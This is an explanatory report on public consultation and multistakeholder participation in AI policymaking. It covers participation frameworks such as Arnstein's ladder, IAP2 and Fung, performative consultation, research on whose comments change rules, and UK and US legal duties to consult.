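# Public consultation and multistakeholder participation in AI policy: when input changes decisions and when it is for show

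## What do consultation and multistakeholder participation mean?

In a public consultation, a decision-maker invites people to comment on a question or proposal for a limited time, then makes the decision itself. Governments have consulted the public for decades on matters such as roads, pollution limits and town planning. Governments, international bodies and AI companies now hold consultations on artificial intelligence too. In a multistakeholder process, governments, companies, civil society and experts all take part in drafting or deciding, with varying shares of power. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, unions, campaign groups and professional bodies. People dispute whether participants in either kind of process have any influence, meaning that the final decision differs from what it would have been without them.

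Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

Several kinds of body make rules for these models. Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes, as John Bailey describes in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Agencies fill in the details. In California, the Office of Emergency Services collects reports of serious safety incidents, and the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definition of a frontier model. Under the statute, the department must consider input from stakeholders, "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The list does not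 name unions, charities or the general public, though "including" leaves it open.

Standards bodies have a role because large developers must explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety plans. The companies write those plans themselves. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an arrangement in which companies design the risk practices and government checks them. Some rules have no statutory basis. In October 2026, the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, interprets as a path toward self-regulation.

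The companies disagree about who should hold the power in future. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block a model's release. Google proposes an industry-funded body, supervised by government, to which developers would certify their own models. Meta rejects review before release. People who want a say need to know which body is deciding, because commenting to an agency has little effect if a company has already settled the matter in its own safety plan.

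### The main formats

| Format | What a participant does | Who sets the question | Who gets in | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | Sends comments on a proposal or a list of questions | The body that asks | Usually anyone | The body that asks |
| Request for information | Sends facts and views, often before any proposal exists | An agency | Usually anyone | The agency, which may propose nothing |
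| Roundtable | Talks with officials or ministers | The host | Mostly invited guests | The host |
| Drafting group | Proposes and disputes wording | The body that commissions the text | Applicants or nominees who meet set criteria | Chairs settle the draft; the commissioning body accepts or rejects it |
| Mini-public | Hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations | The commissioning body | People drawn by lottery | Usually the commissioning body |
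| Online opinion mapping | Votes on short statements and adds new ones | The organiser at first, then partly the participants | Anyone, or a recruited sample | The organiser |
| Company-run exercise | Answers, votes or deliberates on how a product should behave | The company | People the company recruits | The company |

An agency that issues a request for information usually has no legal duty to reply to the comments it receives. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the US form of written consultation for binding rules, the agency must answer the significant comments when it issues the final rule.

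The people who write a consultation's questions can largely determine the answers. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) attacked how US anti-poverty programmes treated the people they served, and described survey after survey in which poor mothers asked for small playgrounds. Most of the mothers did not know what else was on offer. Arnstein argued that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that a free health insurance plan was possible. Similarly, a questionnaire about how to label AI-generated images would miss the main concern of a respondent who is worried about losing work to image generators.

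Roundtables give fewer people more of an official's attention, and they leave less of a public record. Australia's 2023 consultation on "responsible AI" received 510 written submissions and published 447 of them. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, also counted three ministerial roundtables with 64 participants, eight other roundtables with 140, and an online town hall with 345. They could not verify who attended these events because the government released no details of the participants. If a discussion is not recorded, outsiders cannot compare what was said with the policy that followed, as they can with written submissions.

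Participants work most closely with the text in a drafting group. The EU used one for its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Independent chairs wrote the drafts, and participants commented on each successive version.

Mini-publics answer a weakness of every open invitation. Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, observed that people who turn up by choice tend to be wealthier and better educated than the rest, or to hold stronger views, and that random selection is the best guarantee of a group that resembles the population. (Fung himself uses "mini-public" more loosely, for almost any body that gathers citizens to discuss or decide.)

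Opinion mapping omits discussion so that more people can take part. On Polis, the best-known tool, people vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that win support across the groups. Because participants write many of the statements, they can raise subjects the organiser left out.

Companies have borrowed several of these methods. In 2023 Anthropic used Polis to gather the views of about 1,000 Americans on the principles a chatbot should follow. Such exercises are a small part of what companies mean by involving stakeholders. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners, interviewed ten of them, and found that commercial priorities such as customer value and legal compliance motivated most stakeholder involvement. The study covered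 product development rather than public policy, but company-run exercises have to compete for time and money in that setting.

### Scales of participation

Arnstein's ladder is still the usual starting point. Its eight rungs rank processes by how much power citizens have over the result. On the bottom two, officials use the meeting to win participants' support (manipulation) or to correct their supposed failings (therapy). The middle three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. People can hear and speak, and under placation they may sit on a board, but they cannot make anyone act on what they say. On the top three, citizens bargain with officials (partnership), hold most of the votes (delegated power) or run the programme (citizen control).

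*The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI governance and puts user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the tokenistic middle because none creates an enforceable right to influence anything. Kallina and colleagues cite a study that mapped academic projects onto the ladder and found that most gave stakeholders no power over a system's core aims.

By this measure, nearly every comment round on AI stops at the fourth rung, but an example in Arnstein's own article suggests that a process low on the ladder can still influence decisions. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. After residents told them that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, the planners agreed to replace the education scheme with new credit institutions, though the residents had no power to compel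 this. The ladder measures power, which makes influence more likely but is not necessary for it.

Practitioners mostly use a milder scale. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) launched its spectrum in 1998, with five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Each level pairs a goal with a promise to the public. According to IAP2 (2022), a body that chooses "involve" promises that the options it develops will directly reflect people's concerns, and one that chooses "empower" promises: "We will implement what you decide." Even a body that chooses "consult" promises to tell people how their input influenced the decision.

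Aaronson and Moreno used the spectrum to assess calls for comment on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia, and concluded that officials in all three countries had failed to create a feedback loop. If they are right, the three governments fell short of a fairly modest level of participation, one that requires less than citizen control.

IAP2 is revising the spectrum. IAP2 (2026) surveyed practitioners on draft changes until 17 June. Bankhead (2026), who took part in the work, reports in *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* that the working group sent its final recommendations to IAP2's international body in late July. The group recommends no longer counting "inform" as a level of participation, arguing that one-way communication gives nobody influence. It also recommends renaming "consult" to "providing input", because the older word carries legal weight in many countries.

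Fung thought the ladder defective as a tool of analysis, because it runs together a measurement and a verdict. It measures how much influence people have and at the same time treats more as better, although for some problems advice is the right role for the public. His alternative has three separate dimensions:

- **Who takes part.** The range runs from anyone who wishes to come, through targeted recruitment and lotteries, to unpaid local volunteers and the paid representatives of organised interests.
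- **How they communicate.** People may only listen, or state a preference, or develop one after hearing evidence. In more demanding settings they bargain or deliberate towards a joint decision.
- **How much authority they have.** At the low end participants educate themselves and nothing else happens. Further along they sway public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them, or decide outright.

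The US government's 2024 request for comment on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, was open to all, asked people to state their views, and produced advice. A citizens' panel on the same subject would pick its members by lottery and have them work through the evidence first, but it too would normally produce only advice. The two rank about the same on Arnstein's ladder, while Fung's scheme shows that they differ in who takes part and how, but not in authority.

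The scheme describes how a consultation is designed, though, and the same design can attract very different respondents. Individuals sent 241 of the 326 US comments. In Colombia, which also invited public comments, academics sent 42 of the 73 responses.

### Legitimacy and the reasons for consulting

Political scientists who study the European Union have asked why people should accept decisions they dislike. The German scholar Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds, which Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, summarises with a phrase adapted from Lincoln. Input legitimacy comes from participation *by* the people, mainly through elections, and output legitimacy comes from policies that work *for* the people. Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open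 to consultation *with* the people.

For a frontier AI law, output legitimacy would depend on whether it prevents serious accidents at a tolerable cost, and input legitimacy on whether the legislators who passed it answer to voters. Throughput legitimacy would depend partly on who saw the drafts and whether a small charity got the same hearing as a large developer.

Schmidt classifies the routine consultation of interest groups as throughput, although many people would call it input. She reserves input for elections and for pressure on elected representatives, such as protests and letter-writing campaigns. She argues that a well-run process will hardly persuade the public to accept a bad policy or a lack of democratic control, but a biased or incompetent one can discredit an otherwise sound policy. Her argument is conceptual, and she did not test it on AI policy. If it holds there, a sham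 consultation could do a ministry considerable harm, while a good one would help it less than it may hope.

Decision-makers often consult for several reasons at once, one of which is to get information. Fung cites John Dewey's remark that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, and adds that people need only complain to officials to provide this information, not deliberate. Frontier AI makes this more complicated because the companies that the rules would bind hold much of the technical knowledge. Aaronson and Moreno warn that the experts officials rely on often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate AI.

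Another reason for public participation is to secure consent. Fung considers a policy legitimate when citizens have good reasons to support or obey it. Officials most easily lose touch with the public, he argues, on issues that arise between elections or cut across party lines. AI fits that description well. He thinks advisory forums can make policy on such issues legitimate if they are representative and give people time to think.

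Fung is much less hopeful that advisory forums can make policy fairer. His main example is the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, which from 1989 let open neighbourhood assemblies set priorities for its capital budget. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75 to 98 percent, and sewer coverage from 45 to 98 percent. Fung attributes these gains to the assemblies' real authority over the money. He argues that where the existing arrangement benefits the well-off, officials typically ignore recommendations that are merely advice. Almost every format in the table above is advisory, so these formats are of doubtful use to anyone whose complaint about AI policy is that companies have too much power.

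The last reason is political cover. Arnstein wrote that participation without a transfer of power lets officials claim that they considered all sides and gives them evidence that they went through the required motions. Organisations seldom admit to this reason. Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents on responsible AI from 29 organisations and identified five expected benefits of involving stakeholders, none of which is political cover. The five are a better balance of power, a better understanding of the setting in which a system operates, earlier warning of risks, more trust, and public scrutiny.

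### Performative consultation

A consultation is performative when the organisers present it as shaping a decision that the responses could not or did not affect. This can happen in three ways, and each leaves different evidence.

Officials may consult the public after they have already made the decision. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where 300 residents came to discuss a grant proposal that officials had drawn up without them. To prove that this was "participation in planning", the director asked for a show of hands on each component, such as who favoured a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. The best evidence that a decision came first is a signed contract, budget line or ministerial promise that predates the call for comments.

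Officials may also collect responses and ignore them. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, point to cities that require participation workshops before they grant a building permit. The workshop can then become a formality in which the experts who run it disregard what people tell them. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from a case where officials considered every objection and were not persuaded, because the policy text stays the same in both. A reasoned response, meaning a published account of what respondents said, what changed, what the body rejected and why, helps outsiders tell the two apart. Countries differ on whether the law requires one.

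Selective use is the hardest form to detect because everything the officials quote is real. They cite only the respondents who agree with the plan, or report that "many" favoured an option without saying how many opposed it. Arnstein described a citizens' committee that city officials brought out whenever they needed to promote an urban renewal plan. Outsiders can detect selective use only by reading all the responses, and not every government publishes them. Aaronson and Moreno chose their three countries partly because all three publish responses, and they note that Canada withholds comments for privacy reasons.

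Sloane and colleagues warn the machine learning field about "participation-washing", a wider term that covers both consultation for show and cases in which people contribute a great deal and receive nothing. For example, someone who labels street signs to get past a website's security check is helping to build an AI system, usually without knowing it and without pay. They object to such cases as extractive, because the developer benefits from the work and calls it participation. Performative consultation and this kind of exploitation can each occur without the other.

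An organiser can honestly offer people a small role. Fung notes that officials at most public hearings commit only to hearing testimony and considering it. IAP2 holds that different levels of participation are legitimate depending on the goals, time, resources and level of public concern, so long as the organiser is clear about what it promises at each level. Arnstein considered consultation on its own a sham, however candid the invitation, because it gives no assurance that anyone will heed the answers. She was asking who holds power, whereas IAP2 asks whether the organiser kept its word. Suppose a ministry announces that it has already decided to regulate frontier models and wants comments only on the deadline for reporting accidents. Opponents may fairly object that nobody asked them about the law itself, but they cannot say that the ministry misled them. A developer or charity with a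 good argument may still get the deadline changed.

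## How can we tell whether input changed a rule, and whose input usually does?

In 2015 Gina McCarthy, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on its plan to define which waters federal law protects, and that 87.1 percent were in favour. Balla, Beck and colleagues report in *Lost in the Flood?* that organised campaigns, mostly run by environmental groups such as the Sierra Club, had produced about 90 percent of the comments. The EPA soon issued a final rule of the kind most commenters wanted. But it might have issued the same rule without any comments, because it had written the proposal itself and most of the comments urged it to go ahead.

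Nobody can observe what officials would have decided without the input. Researchers use four main methods to get around this, and each can mislead.

### Four methods

One method is to compare the draft released for comment with the final text and check the changes against what commenters asked for. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) did this for 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution in *Rulemaking in the Shade*. Law students read the agency's summaries of significant comments and recorded whether it had agreed to weaken or strengthen the rule. The summaries seldom named companies, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every weakening and public interest groups for every strengthening. They could not reliably tell big changes from small ones. The students also disagreed a good deal in their coding. For changes won by public interest groups, the reliability score fell to 0.36,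 well below the researchers' target of 0.75.

Comparing drafts can overstate or understate the influence of comments. A change that a comment asked for may have resulted from a court ruling or a new minister instead. A company that wrote in to stop officials from tightening a clause has succeeded if the clause stays the same, but the comparison will show no change.

Preference attainment measures how close the final decision lies to what a participant wanted, whatever the cause. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, give a precise version. They place each group's preferred policy on a line from 0 to 100, along with the outcome and the "reversion point", which is the policy that would apply if no new law passed. Then:

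success = |preferred policy − reversion point| − |preferred policy − outcome|

A group's score is its distance from the old policy minus its distance from the new one. When the EU was deciding on noise limits for car tyres, manufacturers wanted to keep the old limits (0) and environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100). The outcome was 75, so the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75 and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

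An environmental group that lobbied for months would get the same score as one that did nothing if both wanted the same limit. Dür and colleagues therefore call their measure success rather than influence, and accept that some of it may be luck. The results also depend heavily on the choice of starting point. In their data, the final law was closer to what the typical business group wanted than to what the typical citizen group wanted. But the business group gained less, because its position was close to the old policy and the law moved away from that policy.

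Tracing means reconstructing a decision from files, meeting logs and interviews to find out who suggested what, and when. For the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec read all the comments and logs of officials' meetings with interested parties, according to a review in Jotwell. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed hundreds of citizens' proposals to Spanish councils through official records, press reports and 162 interviews.

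Tracing can show that a request came before a decision, which the other methods often cannot. It takes so much work that researchers usually trace only a few cases. It also depends on what officials wrote down and what people remember. The Spanish fieldwork took place three to seven years after the events, and the team excluded some proposals because key informants contradicted one another.

Researchers can also ask the officials. In a UK survey that Font and colleagues cite, only a third of local authorities felt that public participation had a significant effect on final decisions. Officials know things that no document records, but they have reasons to exaggerate how well they listened or to play down a lobbyist's part, and they may not know which meeting changed their minds. They seem more reliable about what each group wanted. Dür and colleagues checked 251 of the positions that European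 Commission officials had described to them against the groups' written submissions, and the two sources agreed closely (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

### A worked example

Suppose a ministry publishes a proposed rule on reporting accidents with AI systems, and respondents request 100 distinct changes. The final rule includes 40 of them, none of which were in the proposal. The ministry can truthfully say that it adopted 40 percent of what people asked for. Comparing the drafts would give the same figure, and so would simply counting how many of the respondents' preferences the final rule satisfies.

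Then someone obtains the ministry's internal files. Of the 40 changes, 28 already stood in an unpublished draft that officials had finished before the consultation opened. Another 5 came from a different source, because the finance ministry had insisted on them. That leaves

40 − 28 − 5 = 7

so the consultation can take credit for at most 7 of the 100 requests. It may deserve less, since officials might have thought of some of the 7 themselves. The sum also assumes that the 28 would have survived anyway. If officials had been about to delete ten of them and supportive responses changed their minds, the consultation did more than the subtraction shows, but a researcher would need evidence of that, such as a memo.

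The unpublished draft may already reflect someone's influence. Suppose a trade association made 10 of the 100 requests, and the final rule contains 8 of them. Seven of those 8 were already in the unpublished draft because the association's engineers had met the drafters the previous spring. A charity also made 10 requests and got 2, both as a result of the consultation. The charity therefore did better in the consultation, by 2 to 1, although the association did better over the whole life of the rule, by 8 to 2.

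If the ministry had published the later draft as its proposal, the association's seven points would already have been in it. Anyone comparing the proposal with the final rule would then have credited the association with only one change.

### Influence before and after the comment period

US courts can strike down a final rule that departs too far from the proposal people commented on, so agencies try to settle the substance before publishing the proposal. At that stage they generally don't have to record whom they talk to. E. Donald Elliott, a former EPA general counsel, compared the formal comment round to Kabuki, the stylised Japanese theatre, because he thought the real exchange took place elsewhere.

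Wagner and colleagues could count these early contacts because the EPA had logged many of them voluntarily. On average, the agency had 178 contacts with outside groups per rule before it published a proposal. Industry accounted for 84 informal contacts and another 86 that arose from formal requests for information. State regulators had 9, and public interest groups had 0.7. (The article puts industry's lead over public interest groups in informal contacts at 170 to one or more, but its own averages imply about 120 to one.)

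Part of the explanation is innocent, because regulators need information that companies have. To limit emissions from boat building, for instance, the EPA has to know what equipment the cleanest plants use. But companies can also draft rules themselves. One corporate official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese that the company had spent nine months turning its own operating practices into a 300-page draft regulation, which it gave to the EPA before the agency had really started work. The official thought the draft had "a tremendous impact".

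However, contact alone does not show influence. Industry often became involved before the EPA wrote its first draft, so nobody can know what the agency had in mind beforehand, as Wagner and colleagues acknowledge.

*The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2012) partly avoids this problem by studying 19 US transport rules that agencies had opened with an advance notice, a set of questions published before any proposal. The notice gave Yackee an early baseline. Her team recorded whether the agency had moved towards more or less regulation by the time it published a proposal or withdrew the idea, and telephoned people who had responded to the notice. Of the 126 who said whether they had also communicated privately with officials about the rule, 49 had done so. Private lobbying still appeared to matter after she controlled for other ways of taking part. Among the 91 participants who got the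 general shift they wanted, 68 had wanted less regulation.

Her measure of influence relies partly on lobbyists' ratings of their own effect, which they may inflate. It also treats everyone who wanted less regulation as a winner whenever the agency moved that way. Still, her sample included rules that agencies abandoned, and she found tentative evidence that private lobbying contributed to their withdrawal. Most studies miss this kind of influence because an abandoned rule leaves no final text to compare.

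Besides lobbying the agency that writes a rule, interested parties can meet with the White House staff who review important rules. The Center for Progressive Reform, in *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, reports that industry supplied 65 percent of the participants in these meetings and public interest groups 12 percent. Rules discussed at these meetings were 29 percent more likely to change. The meetings may not have caused the changes, since controversial rules probably attract more meetings and are changed more often anyway.

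Litigation can weaken changes that commenters won in a final rule. About 267 individuals and groups commented on an EPA rule about wood preserving, but only three went on to challenge it in court. According to Coglianese, the litigation undercut points that Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won during the comment period, so a researcher who looked only at the final rule would have counted those points as victories.

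### Does business usually get its way?

The best-known evidence that business comments change rules comes from *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006). *A Bias Towards Business?* analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses' share of the comments rose. Businesses sent over 57 percent of the comments in this sample, and public interest groups sent 6 percent.

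Participation was even more lopsided in the air pollution rules that Wagner and colleagues studied. Industry sent 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups 4 percent. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules, partly because reading such technical documents takes money and expertise. Of the significant changes the EPA made after the comment period, 83 percent weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

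This imbalance does not necessarily mean that the EPA favoured industry. An agency can delete a requirement at little legal risk, but if it adds one that nobody has had a chance to comment on, it may have to hold another comment round. Public interest groups may also have asked for more ambitious changes. The EPA has a reputation for resisting capture (control by the firms it regulates), which makes the imbalance harder to attribute to bias towards industry.

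Other studies find no such advantage. In 1998 the political scientist Marissa Golden examined eight federal rules and found that agencies resisted major changes. When they did make changes, they tended to side with the proposal's supporters over its critics. *Failure to Capture* investigates a 2015 US rule on rail tank cars and concludes that businesses have nothing close to systematic control of rulemaking, though a single rule is weak evidence for such a general claim. *Who has a say in Washington* (Sunlight Foundation, 2014) reports that when policy historians credit interest groups with a significant change in US policy, they often name advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, although businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. But historians mostly write about landmark reforms rather than narrow rules such as an emission standard for boat builders.

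Dür and colleagues found that business was less successful than citizen groups at lobbying the EU. They interviewed Commission officials about 70 laws proposed between 2008 and 2010, and mapped the positions of 1,043 lobbying groups and firms on 112 disputed issues. On their success score, citizen groups averaged 25.2 and business averaged −1.8. The outcome was better than the old policy for 65 percent of citizen groups and worse for 12 percent. For business, it was better for 39 percent and worse for 44 percent.

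The researchers' explanation is that the Commission and most citizen groups want regulation, while business defends the status quo. If so, citizen groups may owe much of their success to a powerful ally that would have acted anyway. The researchers control for the distance between each group's position and the Commission's, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. They also concede that business may be good at keeping issues off the agenda, which their data cannot capture.

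Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) covered 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy issues. According to Dür and colleagues, she found that the type of group made no difference to lobbying success.

Visibility may explain much of the disagreement. Yackee and Yackee studied rules that attracted little attention, whereas nearly all the EU laws in Dür and colleagues' sample had reached a minimum level of public visibility. In that sample, business averaged 9.6 on issues where groups disagreed little and −8.7 where they disagreed a lot. Scores also varied with the power of the European Parliament, which is easier for citizen groups to reach than national ministers are. Where Parliament shared the final decision, business scored −2.6 and citizen groups 30.8. Where it could only give an opinion, business scored 23.6 and citizen groups 14.1.

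An American study found a similar pattern. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, analysed 1,444 interest group comments on 40 rules and found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence, while attention from the president did not. Business seems to have the most influence on technical matters that few other people are following.

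### Which requests succeed?

Most requests fail, whoever makes them, though the failure rate depends on what researchers count. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) summarises a study by Love of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no corresponding change to the binding text roughly two-thirds of the time. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, counted issues rather than citations and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised.

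*DOCKET* (2026) looked for borrowed wording by using a language model to classify 1,000 pairs, each a comment and a provision on the same subject. In 13.8 percent of the pairs, the agency used phrasing from the comment in the final rule, and in another 15.8 percent it addressed the concern in its own words. A human checker confirmed 80 percent of the supposed borrowings. Every provision in the sample was new or had changed since the proposal, so the share for comments in general is probably lower.

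Love's result is compatible with the research on business influence, because most comments can fail while the few that succeed come mainly from business. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) presents the two as competing.

Technical detail seems to help. Balla and colleagues compared 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 EPA rules from 2012 to 2016 with 417 comments that companies and organisations wrote on their own behalf. In a mass comment campaign, an organisation supplies a text and its supporters send it in. The EPA's published replies mentioned about four-fifths of each kind at least once, but they referred to each campaign three times on average and to each company's or organisation's own comment 14 times.

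The researchers then looked at up to five features of each rule, such as its deadlines and the number of firms it covered, and checked whether the final version had moved the way each commenter wanted. On average, 26 percent of the features moved the way campaigns wanted, and 42 percent moved the way organisations wanted. The gap may reflect who sent the comments rather than what they contained. Regulated firms and their associations wrote 81 percent of the organisations' comments, while groups that generally wanted stricter rules ran 68 percent of the campaigns. In one of the three statistical models, the difference between the two kinds of comment was too small to rule out chance.

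Still, agencies have a legal reason to take detailed comments seriously. An agency that dismisses a well-documented technical objection may lose in court, while ignoring a short plea to "do your job" carries much less legal risk. Agencies also accept small changes more readily than large ones. *When Will They Listen?* found that requests for clearer wording led to changes more than half the time, and requests for a different policy did so much less often.

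People disagree about whether the number of comments should matter. The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (2021) argues that 50,000 identical comments usually add nothing beyond the first, because rulemaking is not a referendum. A commentary from the Center for Progressive Reform objects that people who borrow a group's wording are still expressing their own views, and that companies pay professionals to write their comments.

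Campaigns sometimes appear to succeed. In 2014 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to let internet providers sell faster access to those who paid more, then changed the plan in the direction most commenters wanted. Balla and colleagues suggest that a large campaign alerts politicians to an issue their voters care about, which would explain how it can succeed with little technical content.

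Klüver argues that a group's success in lobbying also depends on the whole camp of groups that want the same thing on an issue. She found that camps did better when they supplied more information, had more citizen support and had more economic power. A small charity in a strong camp can therefore do well, and a large company may lose if the rest of its industry is on the other side. Klüver used groups' submissions to Commission consultations to work out what they wanted. In an earlier paper, she used Wordfish, a program that places documents on a scale according to the words they contain. This makes it possible to study thousands of groups, but researchers may mistake similar vocabulary for similar demands.

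The mix of groups in a camp may also matter. In work she discussed with the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar finds that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. An official who hears the same request from a trade body, a union and a charity has less reason to dismiss it as self-interest.

A proposal's cost and its fit with what officials already want can matter more than who makes it. Font and colleagues followed 571 proposals from 39 participatory processes that Spanish local councils ran between 2007 and 2011. Councils carried out 36 percent of the proposals in full, modified or partly carried out about a third, and rejected or dropped about a third. The researchers estimated how various features affected a proposal's chance of full adoption, holding the others constant.

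| Feature | Chance of full adoption with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and civil servants both strongly support the proposal | 46% | 17% |
| The proposal is expensive | 24% | 49% |
| Outside funding is available | 49% | 31% |
| The proposal challenges existing practice | 26% | 42% |
| It comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents help allocate public money | 51% | 30% |
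| The process had facilitators, outside consultants and good information | 45% | 24% (none of the three) |

Councils chose proposals that were cheap or close to their own preferences, which Font and colleagues call cherry-picking. The figures record what happened to the proposals but don't measure how much the public influenced the councils. Support inside the council was the strongest predictor of adoption, but a council that already liked an idea might have carried it out without hearing it from residents. Adoption is much better evidence of influence when the proposal is expensive and goes against the council's existing policy.

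How councils ran the process also mattered, while the size and wealth of the town had no significant effect. Participatory budgeting probably does well because the council has usually committed the money in advance, which leaves officials fewer chances to alter or drop a proposal later. The benefit of facilitators and good information is harder to interpret, because a council that pays for them may have been more willing to act on the results from the start.

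## When must a government take responses into account?

Governments can usually ignore responses to a public consultation unless a statute, a court ruling or their own promise prevents it. Where a legal duty exists, it covers how officials handle the responses but leaves the decision to them.

### The United Kingdom

No general law obliges British ministers to consult. A duty arises when a statute imposes one, when officials have promised to consult, or when they have done so often enough that people can fairly expect it again. The courts then apply four rules, called the Gunning principles after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent:

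- Officials must consult while the proposal is still at a formative stage.
- They must give enough reasons for it to let people consider it properly and respond.
- They must allow enough time.
- They must conscientiously take the responses into account when they decide.

A minister may therefore start with a preferred option, but not with a settled decision.

The UK's highest court first approved these principles in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), surprisingly late according to *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2014). Central government had cut its funding for Haringey's council tax relief by a tenth, and the council asked residents how to share the loss among claimants. It did not mention that it could instead raise council tax, cut services or draw on its reserves, and only about 20 of the 1,287 responses brought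 up such alternatives. The court unanimously ruled the consultation unlawful because the council should have briefly described the options it had rejected and given its reasons.

This partly solves the problem Arnstein saw in the playground surveys. But the claimant gained little, because the court did not order a fresh consultation, which it thought would be disproportionate, and the cut stood. Broach (2014), in *R (Moseley) v LB Haringey*, also considered it an open question how far the ruling extends to consultations that no statute requires, or to consultees with specialist knowledge. Both questions matter for frontier AI, where developers usually know the alternatives and most other respondents do not.

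The best-known case about a broken promise to consult concerns nuclear power. In 2003 the government promised "the fullest public consultation" before changing its policy of not supporting new nuclear power stations. In July 2006, after a consultation, ministers backed new stations, and Greenpeace sued. Thornton and Edwards explain in *Power hungry* that Greenpeace relied on the promise as a legitimate expectation, meaning an assurance that the courts will protect.

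Mr Justice Sullivan ruled for Greenpeace in February 2007. He found that crucial information about the cost of the stations and the disposal of their waste emerged only after the consultation, according to World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'*. He set a high bar for such challenges. Hindsight would almost always suggest improvements, he said in a passage reproduced in *Greenpeace Ltd v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*, but this was "most emphatically not the test". He found that in this case, however, something had gone "clearly and radically wrong". The remedy was a declaration, according to Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007).

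The government accepted the ruling and consulted again. Greenpeace and other environmental groups walked out of the second consultation, which they considered biased. In January 2008, eleven months after the ruling, ministers again decided to support new nuclear power stations. The case had forced them to give the public more information and had delayed their decision, but the court had no power to make them change their minds. The repeated decision does not prove that the second consultation was for show.

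Since 2015, judges in England and Wales have had to refuse a remedy for a flawed consultation if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the flaw, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. They therefore have to estimate what officials would have done if the consultation had been sound, as researchers who study influence also do.

Officials can also avoid the Gunning principles by asking for views without proposing anything. The UK government surveyed disabled people online before publishing a disability strategy in 2021. The High Court treated the survey as a consultation and found it unlawful. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023) because the survey gathered information and did not put forward a proposal. The government's 2023 white paper on AI did contain proposals,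 so the principles probably applied to its consultation even though no statute required one.

### The United States

US federal agencies have a firmer duty when they make binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, notice-and-comment rulemaking normally runs as follows:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule, or a description of the issues, and cites its legal authority.
2. Anyone may send written comments. The Act sets no minimum period, but agencies often allow 30 to 60 days.
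3. The agency considers the comments and may revise the rule, within the limits that courts place on departures from the proposal.
4. It publishes the final rule with a statement of its reasons, in which it must answer the significant comments. The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later.
5. People whom the rule harms can sue, and a court can set it aside if the agency acted arbitrarily.

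A comment is significant if it raises a point that, if true, would cast doubt on the agency's reasoning or require a change to the rule. An agency can group similar comments and answer them together, and it need not reply to someone who only states support or opposition.

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the EPA had probably acted arbitrarily because it gave no reasoned answer to a question raised in public comments. The EPA wanted power plants and factories in 23 states to cut pollution that drifts into other states, and it had worked out which cuts were cost-effective for the whole group. Commenters asked whether the same cuts would still make sense if some states dropped out. By the time the case reached the Court, litigation had taken 12 of the 23 out of the plan. While the litigation continued, the Court suspended the plan for the companies and states that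 had sued. The four dissenting justices thought that the commenters had barely raised the point and that the EPA's method did not depend on how many states took part.

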